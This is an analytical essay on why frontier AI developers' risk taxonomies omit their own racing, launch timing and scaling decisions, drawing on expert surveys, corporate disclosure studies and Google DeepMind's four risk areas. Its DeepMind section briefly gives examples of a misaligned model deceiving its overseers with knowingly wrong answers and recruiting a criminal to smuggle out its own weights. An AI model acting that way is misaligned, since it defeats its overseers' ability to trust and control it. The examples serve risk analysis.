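# Why AI developers' lists of risks leave out their own racing, release timing and scaling decisions

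## What a risk taxonomy is, and which company decisions are in question

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They publish lists of the ways their systems might do harm. These lists are similar across companies and cover people who use a model to make weapons or break into computers, models that malfunction or work against their makers, and wider damage to jobs, politics or public trust. They rarely include the developer itself as a source of risk. Yet a developer decides whether to race a rival, when to release a model and how soon to train a bigger one, and each of those decisions can change how much harm its models do.

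### The lists and where companies publish them

A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the risks of AI into kinds, by who or what causes them or by the harm done. Other dangerous industries have long kept similar lists of their own risks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for methods that AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended taxonomies. To make one, an organisation gathers the risks it already knows about, sorts them under headings and looks for gaps. Ideally, every risk fits under exactly one heading. Koessler and Schuett doubt that full coverage is often possible, so they advise a company to keep at least two complementary lists of catastrophic risks.

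The choice of headings matters because people later use the list as a checklist, which directs their attention. Aviation's scheme for classifying the causes of human error separates unsafe actions by individuals from "latent conditions within the system". An investigator who has recorded the pilot's mistake therefore still has to consider the airline, the schedule or the training. Koessler and Schuett similarly advised that an AI company's taxonomy of risk sources should cover all the main actors, including managers and other AI companies as well as engineers, users and governments.

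AI developers publish their lists of risks in three kinds of document. The least binding is the research paper, in which a company's scientists propose a way to classify risks but the company takes on no obligations. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a Google DeepMind taxonomy of language model risks.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025. The first dates from September 2023. Most of the policies set capability thresholds. If tests show that a model could, for example, give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company has to tighten its protections against theft and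 misuse. Companies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Every threat in METR's table of what each framework covers is something a model might do or a user might do with it.

Unlike the other entries in that table, automated AI research concerns how fast AI is developed. METR describes the danger as AI models "accelerating the pace of AI development" by doing the work of expert researchers. The table has no entry for a company that speeds up development by other means.

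A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Companies use the label loosely. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 described a whole product, with several models and a router that chose between them, while Anthropic describes its cards as covering a model's capabilities, its safety tests and decisions about deploying it responsibly. By Anthropic's description, a system card is a natural place for a company to explain a release decision. A framework is published long before any particular launch, so it can at most set rules for one.

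### Risks, risk sources and mitigations

Safety engineers distinguish between harms, risks, risk sources and mitigations, which everyday talk about "AI risks" runs together. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), whose definitions closely follow the international standards, defines risk as the probability that a harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or together with others. A mitigation, which the paper calls a "risk management measure", is anything designed to lower risk. If a hospital loses its records to a cyberattack, the loss of the records is the harm. The attacker and the model that wrote the attacker's code are both risk sources, and a filter that blocks requests for such code is a mitigation.

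By these definitions, most of the "risks" on developers' lists are risk sources. The term "misuse" identifies who caused a harm but not what the harm was, whether a stolen password or an epidemic. Gipiškis and colleagues note that other databases use "risks" for what they call risk sources. This matters here because anyone who sorts risks by cause has already begun to name who is responsible, and has to decide whom to include.

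The standard definition of a risk source does not exclude the developer. Gipiškis and colleagues count people's actions and failures to act as possible sources, along with weaknesses in the mitigations themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also includes organisational characteristics, such as unclear authority over decisions. It found that many company frameworks focus mostly on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and treat the circumstances of deployment less systematically. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett suggested that competition which leads companies to cut corners might be a particularly important source of catastrophic risk.

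Deciding how far back to trace a risk is hard, though, because sources of risk have sources of their own, as Koessler and Schuett point out. An attacker may use a model whose launch date was a response to a rival's announcement, which was itself a response to investors. A list that followed every such chain to its end would be useless. Leaving out the launch date might therefore be sensible editing, but it might also be convenient for the developer.

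### Competitive conduct

Competitive conduct means a developer's own choices about whether to race rivals, when to release and how fast to scale. It is narrower than competitive dynamics, the general condition in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety. A company can warn at length about competitive dynamics without mentioning its own conduct. Even if it admits to that conduct, it remains free to continue.

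The effects of entering or intensifying a race are the hardest to trace. A company that trails the leader might announce that it will overtake within a year and buy the chips to do it. Its own testing may be as careful as before, but the decision adds danger through how other companies respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account, in which one company cuts back its safety testing to deploy sooner, the rest feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same competitive positions as before.

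Some experimental evidence supports the part about matching. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose each round between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

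This evidence is only suggestive. Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses was supported. The frequency of Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The findings about opponents and position come from later exploratory analysis. Moreover, the setback in the game fell on the player who had taken the risk, whereas a frontier model can hurt people who had no part in the race.

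In theory, too, racing does not always make harm more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common danger of disaster. The firms race forever if the danger is low and do not race if it is high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the commercial value of a reliable product can encourage companies to be safer. Racing could still raise the chance of harm, but it is much less clear how much a given company's entry into the race raises it.

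Release timing is more straightforward. A company might plan eight weeks of testing, learn that a rival will launch next month, and release its model after two. Gipiškis and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, may alone need hundreds of hours from several experts, and they list setting aside enough staff and time before deployment as a separate mitigation. Testers will find fewer weaknesses in two weeks than in eight, though releasing early does not have this effect if the tests are already finished. Their catalogue also has an entry on developers with similar models who disagree about how cautiously to release them, especially under competitive pressure. It is labelled a "risk management measure", which looks like a mistake, because the text describes the danger that malicious users can simply switch to a developer that releases without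 restrictions.

The remaining choice is to scale up before safeguards are ready. A company might start training a much larger model while its security team is still building protections against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A possibly dangerous model would then exist for some months without those protections. If someone stole a copy of the weights during that time, the company could not take it back.

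Companies have recognized this problem. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, eight set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Most frameworks therefore include a decision about scaling among their mitigations, as a commitment to stop if the company's safeguards are not good enough. The frameworks do not list the decision to go ahead regardless among the threats.

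### Misuse, accident and structure

Many lists of AI risks are based on the division into misuse, accident and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short essay for the website Lawfare. Both were scholars of politics, and they thanked OpenAI, among others, for institutional support. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into only misuse and accident. Misuse covered people who use AI unethically, especially with malice, and accident covered systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

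Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both headings focused attention on the "last step in a causal chain", the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, and so steered policy towards punishing culprits and training better engineers. They wanted a further heading for how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape technology. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they may still have helped to bring on the war.

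Their other example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Anyone classifying the death from a list with only "accident" on it would have recorded a faulty car and left out the decision to disable the brake and the pressures behind it.

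Competition in general fits under "structure", but a single company's conduct fits badly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the headings apart by asking what would happen if one party behaved differently. In cases of misuse and accident, a change in one person's behaviour could significantly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from situations where such a change would leave the level of risk about the same. Google DeepMind later built a similar condition into its definition of structural risk. By that test the Uber crash is an awkward example, because the victim would probably have lived if one company had left one braking system on. The structural part is the pressure on engineers, which the next team would still have faced.

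The word also affects how people assign blame. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another participant said that negligence falls somewhere between accident and misuse. Knowingly shipping a product too early seems to fall there too.

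An invented incident illustrates the gap. A developer plans to release a coding model in June, after eight weeks of testing. A rival announces a launch for early May, so the developer releases in late April, after two weeks of testing. A certain roundabout phrasing gets the model to write malicious software that it would otherwise refuse to write. In May a criminal finds the phrasing and uses the software to lock a hospital out of its records.

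Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each week of testing gives the developer a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw. The chance of missing it is then 0.8⁸, or about 17%, after eight weeks and 0.8², or 64%, after two. The launch date meets the definition of a risk source because launching after two weeks instead of eight nearly quadruples the chance that the flaw reaches the public.

Somebody at the company now files the incident under "misuse", because the criminal acted deliberately and against the developer's intent. They list the harm as a cyberattack, and the mitigations as a better filter and a ban on the criminal's account. The form is complete and correct, but it doesn't mention the April launch. Filing the case under "accident" because of the flaw would not help much, since that entry would describe the model rather than the launch. Filing it under "structure" would bring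 in the rival and the market, but would imply that the developer could have done little by itself, although six more weeks of testing would probably have caught the flaw.

The company could have identified its launch date as a cause of the harm had it looked. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which analysts start from a bad outcome and keep asking why it happened. In the invented case, three or four such questions lead from the harm at the hospital to the launch date. Koessler and Schuett also warn that the method works poorly when there is feedback between competitors, as there is in this case. If the rival's May model had the same flaw, the criminal could have used that one, and the developer's waiting would have delayed the harm by a week or two. How much one company's decision matters depends on what the others do, which is a serious reason to treat the whole subject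 as a collective problem.

The two main explanations for why developers leave such decisions off their lists are self-interest and a division of labour. A company that names its own release schedule as a danger gives an argument to regulators and to the lawyers of anyone the model later harms, and it invites limits on choices it would rather make alone. As for the division of labour, the people who write a technical taxonomy can retrain a model or filter its outputs, but they cannot settle the competition between companies, which is work for boards, legislatures and industry-wide agreements. Both explanations could be true of the same document, but they have different implications for the companies' governance documents. If the division of labour explains the omission, those documents should describe the missing decisions specifically enough to act on. If self-interest explains it, the decisions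 should be vague or absent there too, at least wherever naming them would hurt the company.

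## How often companies name racing among AI risks, and how outside lists treat it

Both explanations assume there is an omission to explain, and that needs checking. Racing could be missing from company lists because nobody thinks of it as something to list. If academics and independent institutes also left it out, the companies would only be following custom.

### Lists written outside the companies

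People outside the companies do list racing as a risk. The largest collection of AI risk lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases and preprint servers, retrieved 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts recommended more, and by December 2025 the collection held 74 documents with 1,725 entries. To sort the entries, the team took an existing taxonomy and changed its headings until the entries fit, which produced seven domains and 24 narrower risks.

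"Competitive dynamics" is one of the 24 entries, listed under socioeconomic and environmental harm alongside inequality and failures of regulation. Because the entries had to fit what other people had already written, this one is evidence that racing appears in published lists, but not that many lists include it or that anyone ranks it highly. The welfare of AI systems also has an entry, though only 3% of the documents discuss it.

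The repository defines racing as developers or "state-like actors" competing for advantage and "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". It therefore lists racing as a risk but defines it as a risk source, something that makes another bad event more likely. The definition also covers both a company that cuts its testing short and a government in an arms race, without specifying whose conduct is at fault.

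The repository is less useful for finding company decisions than its size suggests. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that discussed sources of risk only at a high level of abstraction, or that dealt with how organisations assess risk. They added this rule after registering their research plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of harms, but it might well have excluded a paper on how commercial pressure distorts launch decisions.

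The team also sorted the entries by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. "Human" covers both the criminal who misuses a model and the executive who launches it, so nobody can use this coding to count the risks that developers' decisions cause. The timing is more informative, since only 13% of the entries concern the period before deployment, while 62% concern the period after it. A decision to train a larger model or launch it sooner comes before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues remark that risks people cause at that stage get very little attention. Outside lists therefore neglect some of the same risks that the companies do.

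Two lists from 2023 deal more directly with developers' own conduct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has four main headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The race heading covers competition that pushes companies and states into deploying unsafe systems, and the organizational heading covers accidents that arise from how a developer runs itself. A hurried launch could go under either. *TASRA*, a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts risks by who is accountable for them. It has no heading for racing, but its "willful indifference" heading covers creators who, whether or not they have rivals, knowingly let their AI do widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.

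### How seriously experts take racing

The repository records which risks people have written about, without ranking them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks over three anonymous survey rounds in late 2025. Between rounds the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their own. They rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

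Assuming nobody adopts new AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 over the following five years. That tied it for first place with dangerous capabilities (AI abilities that could enable mass harm) and with weapons and cyberattacks. The order at the top means little, since the fifth-place risk scored 3.44. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

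In the survey, a "catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic institutions. The financial threshold is surely easier to reach than the death toll, and the survey acknowledges that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different ones in mind. It describes the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, so the figure is better read as a sign of serious worry than as a forecast.

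The experts also thought that practical, cost-effective measures by organisations and governments would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics from 16.6% to 7%. Their estimate for power centralization, the concentration of power in whoever controls advanced AI, fell less, from 18% to 11%. The panel may think racing is one of the more manageable problems, or high estimates may simply have further to fall. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

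The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a mean rating of 4.8 out of 5 for responsibility for addressing competitive dynamics. Companies that only deploy AI got 3.8 and developers of specialised systems 3.7. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of the obligation to lead, the ability to act and the causal contribution to the harm, so a high rating does not mean that the experts blame developers for the race. The experts also rated governments, regulators and standards bodies highly for most risks.

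In their written comments, experts named race pressure and the advantage of moving first as factors that enable the most severe risks. The panel thus treated racing both as a risk in itself and as something that worsens other risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down to secure its models loses ground to its competitors, while everyone benefits.

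### What the largest companies acknowledge

Largely the same team then looked at what companies themselves tell the public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025, plus another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They searched each company's website, fetched its latest annual report and used language-model agents to look for anything they had missed. In June 2026 they also wrote to the companies asking for corrections, and 16 replied. This produced 539 documents.

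A program searched the documents for 165 terms and extracted the text around each match, which gave 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, classified each passage by whether it acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24. Human coders checked the model's classifications on 500 random passages, and a human reviewer made the final decision for every company and every risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it described any response.

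Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge none. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, named by 41 of the 100. None of the 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics, not even the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These 13 acknowledged more risks than any other group, averaging 8.1 each, compared with 2.9 across the top 100.

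The table compares the five risks that the experts rated most severe with three others. "Severe" harm starts at roughly a hundred deaths or $100 million in losses.

| Risk | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, out of 5 | Companies acknowledging it, of the 100 largest | General-purpose AI developers acknowledging it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
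| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| False information | 51.9% | 4.6 | 16 | 6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 4.8 | 35 | 8 |
| Power centralization | 49.6% | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental harm | 40.4% | 4.3 | 16 | 7 |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 4.6 | 41 | 11 |
| AI misalignment | 39.3% | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |

Racing and power centralization, two risks of which large AI companies would themselves be the source, both scored zero across the top 100. But so did the welfare of AI systems and the loss of a shared sense of reality through personalised misinformation, which don't fit that pattern. Misalignment got only two acknowledgements, although developers write about it constantly in their research. Some risks are missing from these documents because they sound speculative or have no obvious place in a corporate report.

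Saeri and colleagues also tested whether companies acknowledge more severe risks more often. They ranked the risks by the experts' severity ratings and by the number of companies acknowledging them, then measured how well the two rankings agree using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Rho was −0.16, and the team calls severity and acknowledgement uncorrelated. The calculation covered only 23 risks (the team dropped AI welfare because the experts had interpreted the question inconsistently), and the 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28. That is compatible with a weak positive or a moderately strong negative relationship, but it rules out a close match between the two rankings.

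The companies' own exposure was a better predictor of which risks they acknowledged. When experts rated a sector one point more vulnerable to a risk on a five-point scale, a top-100 company in that sector was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge it. A company's responsibility for addressing the risk had no such relationship with acknowledgment. So a bank will probably mention fraud, which threatens the bank, but a developer is no more likely to mention a risk when experts look to developers to deal with it.

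### How much the zero means

Of the 200 companies, only Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company near the bottom of the largest 1,000, counted as acknowledging competitive dynamics. In an e-book on responsible AI, it warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. That warning is about other companies, and no company in the sample was found describing its own racing as a source of risk.

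The count depends partly on the coder's judgment, as one borderline case shows. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, told the Australian government that self-regulation would not be enough to combat "profit motives to mis-apply and carelessly deploy technology". The team labelled this passage as governance failure. Coders could give a passage more than one label, so they could reasonably have added competitive dynamics. Palantir, too, was writing about industry at large. A more lenient coder might have found a few acknowledgements of racing among the top 100, but probably not thirty.

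If the study missed mentions of racing, the coding is a more likely cause than the search. The search used few terms specific to this risk ("AI race", "AI arms race", "competitive pressure" and "responsible scaling"), but it also extracted the text around every mention of "AI". The model's labels matched those of human coders about as well as the coders' labels matched each other, or better, but the test covered only about 7% of the passages, and the team did not select them by type of risk. Since the entire study found only one company that mentioned racing, the test can hardly have measured how well the model identifies the subject. The final reviewer worked from the model's labels and so could easily have missed any passage that the model had missed.

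One group built the categories, ran the expert survey and read the company documents, so its three publications, though consistent, are not independent checks on one another. The rating of 4.8 and the count of zero both depend on a definition that combines corporate and military racing.

The choice of documents probably affects the count more than any of this. Annual reports make up 41% of the collection, while statements of AI principles and documents on AI governance together make up 18%. The team left out model cards and other documents about individual models because they wanted to study companies, not products. This excluded system cards and anything developers wrote in them about their release decisions. The team also left out partnership press releases and most speeches. Alphabet counts as a zero even though researchers at its subsidiary Google DeepMind have written of a "race to the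 bottom". The study's examples quote the first version of Google's safety framework, from May 2024, which Google has since revised.

The finding is therefore only that these companies do not mention racing in the formal documents they address to investors, customers and the public. The omission matters because a regulator or shareholder who relies on those documents will not learn of the risk from them.

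Annual reports do discuss competition, but as a danger to the company itself, such as the risk of falling behind in AI. In the United States, companies must use these reports to tell investors what could hurt the business. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who found that American companies' filings on AI risk dwell mainly on legal and competitive concerns. In its report for 2025, Meta does name its own conduct as a source of risk. It warns that its efforts to develop and deploy AI "expose us to increased and novel risks", including the theft of model weights, but the harm it describes there is to Meta.

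Environmental harm is the one kind of harm to others that companies do attribute to their own expansion. Seven of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, which is outside the top 100, wrote in its 2025 environmental and social report that the rapid development of large language models had greatly increased demand for computing power and so raised energy consumption. There is no sign that Baidu's lawyers objected to this statement.

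The difference is probably that companies have had years of practice at reporting emissions. A common framework has existed since 2017, and some countries have made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that, after Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. For AI, the closest equivalent is the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Its second version appeared in May 2026, and a company can still complete it without naming any AI risk that it faces. Companies may omit racing partly because nobody has asked them about it, an explanation that fits the environmental case better than self-interest or a division of labour does.

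A more serious objection is that the study misses most of the companies in the race. Because the team sampled by market value, it could only include companies with publicly traded shares, so OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI are absent. The 13 general-purpose developers are an odd group to stand in for them. They include the chip maker AMD and the telephone company China Mobile, and the team classified general-purpose AI as the main role of only three, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Among the companies ranked from 101 to 1,000, the random draw produced just two more such developers. The estimate for general-purpose developers in the largest 1,000 therefore has an interval of 0% to 87%, which provides almost no information about them.

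Safety frameworks, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish, fill some of this gap, but METR's table of their contents lists only threats from what a model or its user might do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that companies tend to work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Several of the frameworks do mention competitors, but as a baseline for measuring the company's own risk.

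A short list of threats would be less troubling if the same documents dealt with commercial pressure in their sections on who decides and who can object. Stelling and colleagues scored those sections separately, and the median company got 20%. A company that copied the best practices found among its peers would have got 75%. The median score for having an executive whose job is to manage risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues point out that such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

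This is some, though not strong, evidence against the idea that developers leave racing off their technical lists because they handle it under governance. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could have a powerful risk officer whom its framework never mentions. But an outsider would have no way of knowing that, and could not tell from the framework who, if anyone, can delay a launch when a rival is about to release.

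## Google DeepMind's four risk areas, and the reply that racing belongs to governance

Developers have a good argument for keeping racing off a technical list, and a Google DeepMind paper contains most of it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that equals or beats the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think it could plausibly exist by 2030. Harm is "severe" if its scale matters to humanity as a whole, so a fatal self-driving car crash would not count. The thirty authors include Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, and Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the "structure" heading six years earlier.

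### The four areas

Shah and colleagues group risks into four areas and identify each area's "key driver", the feature of the situation that determines which defences are likely to work.

| Area | What happens | Key driver | In the paper's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
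| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm that the developer did not intend, without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | No |

A hacker who uses a model to attack a power station is misusing it. A model is misaligned if it gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. "Knows" here covers any reason for an output that someone could in principle find in the model or its training, even if the model could not state it. A model that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

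Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For instance, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, and a developer would then need defences against both misuse and misalignment. Their plan omits mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones rare. It also omits structural risks because each tends to need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply.

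### Where racing comes up

The paper later discusses structural risks at more length and defines them differently, as harms that nobody intends and that develop slowly enough for people, in principle, to counteract them. In its examples, AI companions might draw people away from real relationships. AI systems might gradually take over political and economic decisions, help dictatorships entrench themselves, or fix today's values in place. They might also turn out to be conscious, or upset the balance between attack and defence by making attacks easier to deny. The examples don't include a race between AI developers, though it seems to fit both definitions at least as well as the AI companions example does.

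Racing comes up elsewhere in the paper. In their opening summary, Shah and colleagues call for agreed standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". In the introduction, they say race dynamics can make one developer's caution ineffective, but set the subject aside because the paper is about Google DeepMind's approach. When they discuss mistakes, they warn that competitive pressure could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks, and give military use as the example. None of these passages mentions Google DeepMind's own part in the race.

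*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a summary for the company's website, drops the general warning as well. It calls international coordination critical but does not mention competition between developers.

The paper also discusses the speed of AI development at length, but mostly as something that happens to the company. Shah and colleagues treat the growth in computing power for training, about fourfold a year, as a trend to plan around. They warn that if AI research speeds itself up, new capabilities might arrive before anyone has worked out defences against them, and they propose using AI to speed up safety research too. They list slower development among the drawbacks of protections such as guarding a model's weights. Under misuse, they also warn that a model's help with AI research could bring dangerous systems closer, but by their definition a developer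 that uses its own model for the same work is not misusing it.

### The case for leaving racing to governance

A technical list of risks is meant for assigning work, so Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar defences. A team can then look up what it has to build, such as refusal training and account monitoring against a malicious user, or closer oversight of outputs against a misaligned model. No training method or filter will make a company less inclined to race. Adding racing to the list would therefore give engineers nothing to do, and might mislead readers into thinking that somebody was dealing with it.

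The engineers could not end a race even if they had the time. Shah and colleagues argue that if an incautious developer presses ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. Misuse has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a criminal whom one company's model refuses can turn to a less protected one. Standards that everyone follows would help, and the paper calls for them. Shah and colleagues describe technical work as half of the picture and governance as "equally if not more important". On this view, they left racing out because engineers do not control it, even though it affects the risks they work on.

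This is a strong argument for leaving the race between companies off the list. It also fits the paper's general openness about its limits, which a company trying to hide the subject would probably not have encouraged. But the argument doesn't cover a developer's decision about when to release its own model.

### Testing the reply on the paper's own definitions

Three of the four areas define harm by the developer's intent. Misuse and misalignment are harms against that intent, and mistakes are harms the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues discuss in detail how a developer can cause misalignment by accident, for example by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training. But in all three areas the harm goes against the developer's wishes, whether the cause is the user, the model or the world. If a developer knowingly sold a model for a harmful purpose, the harm would not be misuse, because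 the buyer would be doing what the developer intended. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference" heading would fit this case better.

A developer's early launch is also deliberate. In the hypothetical case of the coding model released in April instead of June, the criminal's act counts as misuse. The launch date cannot be classed as misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because the company intended to launch in April and did.

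The remaining area, structural risks, doesn't fit the case either. It requires that changing one party's behaviour would have made no difference, but the company could have kept to June by itself and would probably have prevented the harm. This condition seems to cover companies even though the definition refers to "one person's behaviour", because the definition includes organisations among the agents and the paper's diagram sums up structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault". The longer passage also doesn't match the case, because a company that moves its launch within weeks of a rival's announcement leaves nobody plenty of time to counteract the effects.

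So the launch date fits none of the four areas. Shah and colleagues could fairly answer that they never claimed to cover everything, so the omission isn't inconsistent. But that answer also means they have not assigned the launch date to governance under the structural heading, since it is missing there too.

Sorting risks by mitigation doesn't explain the gap either. Hurried releases could form a group under that rule, since much the same measures address all of them: a minimum period of testing, release to a few users first, or a person with the authority to stop a release. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing in stages as a defence against mistakes. A company can take all of these measures alone. Shah and colleagues exclude issues that "require wider societal engagement", but a company can choose a launch date without it.

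Google DeepMind has a body that could take on this governance work. Dragan and colleagues describe an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which works with a second internal group to review research and projects against the company's principles. They say the council analyses risks and makes recommendations, but they do not say whether it can delay a release. Legg also co-wrote the technical paper, so the team behind it very likely had someone to ask about governance.

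### How much difference one company makes

One could still defend the reply with a factual claim, that one developer's restraint changes little because the others will carry on. A hypothetical race between two developers shows when this is true.

Suppose two developers are racing, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 5% if it is careful and 15% if it is fast. If both go at the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 5% if both are careful, 15% if both are fast, and 13% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%) if only one is fast.

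A developer already in this race would reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points, from 15% to 13%, if it slowed down alone. But the developer that started the race raised the risk by 8 points, from 5% to 13%. The claim that unilateral restraint does little therefore applies only to developers in an existing race, and a company considering whether to start one can't use it as a justification.

Measuring each company's share by the risk it could remove alone also leaves out most of the risk. Racing has added 10 points in total, but each of the two developers can correctly report that its own conduct accounts for a difference of 2. The other 6 points appear in neither company's account. A test for structural risk that asks whether changing one party would have helped has the same flaw.

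The 10 points are the sum of what starting the race adds and what one company could remove by slowing alone, so the less a company can achieve by dropping out, the more damage starting the race did. The split depends on how much speed helps. If a lone fast developer won every time, slowing alone would remove nothing and starting the race would add all 10 points. If it won only 60% of the time, slowing alone would remove 4 points and starting would add 6.

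Understanding all this would not be enough to stop the developers. Suppose the winner receives a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses 200 if there is one, whoever caused it. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 37.5. The other entries, calculated the same way, show what one developer can expect from each choice.

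| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 37.5 | −7 |
| Developer is fast | 42 | 12.5 |

Each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. But if both go fast, they get 12.5 each, when they could have had 37.5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many people who favour racing think it describes the real situation.

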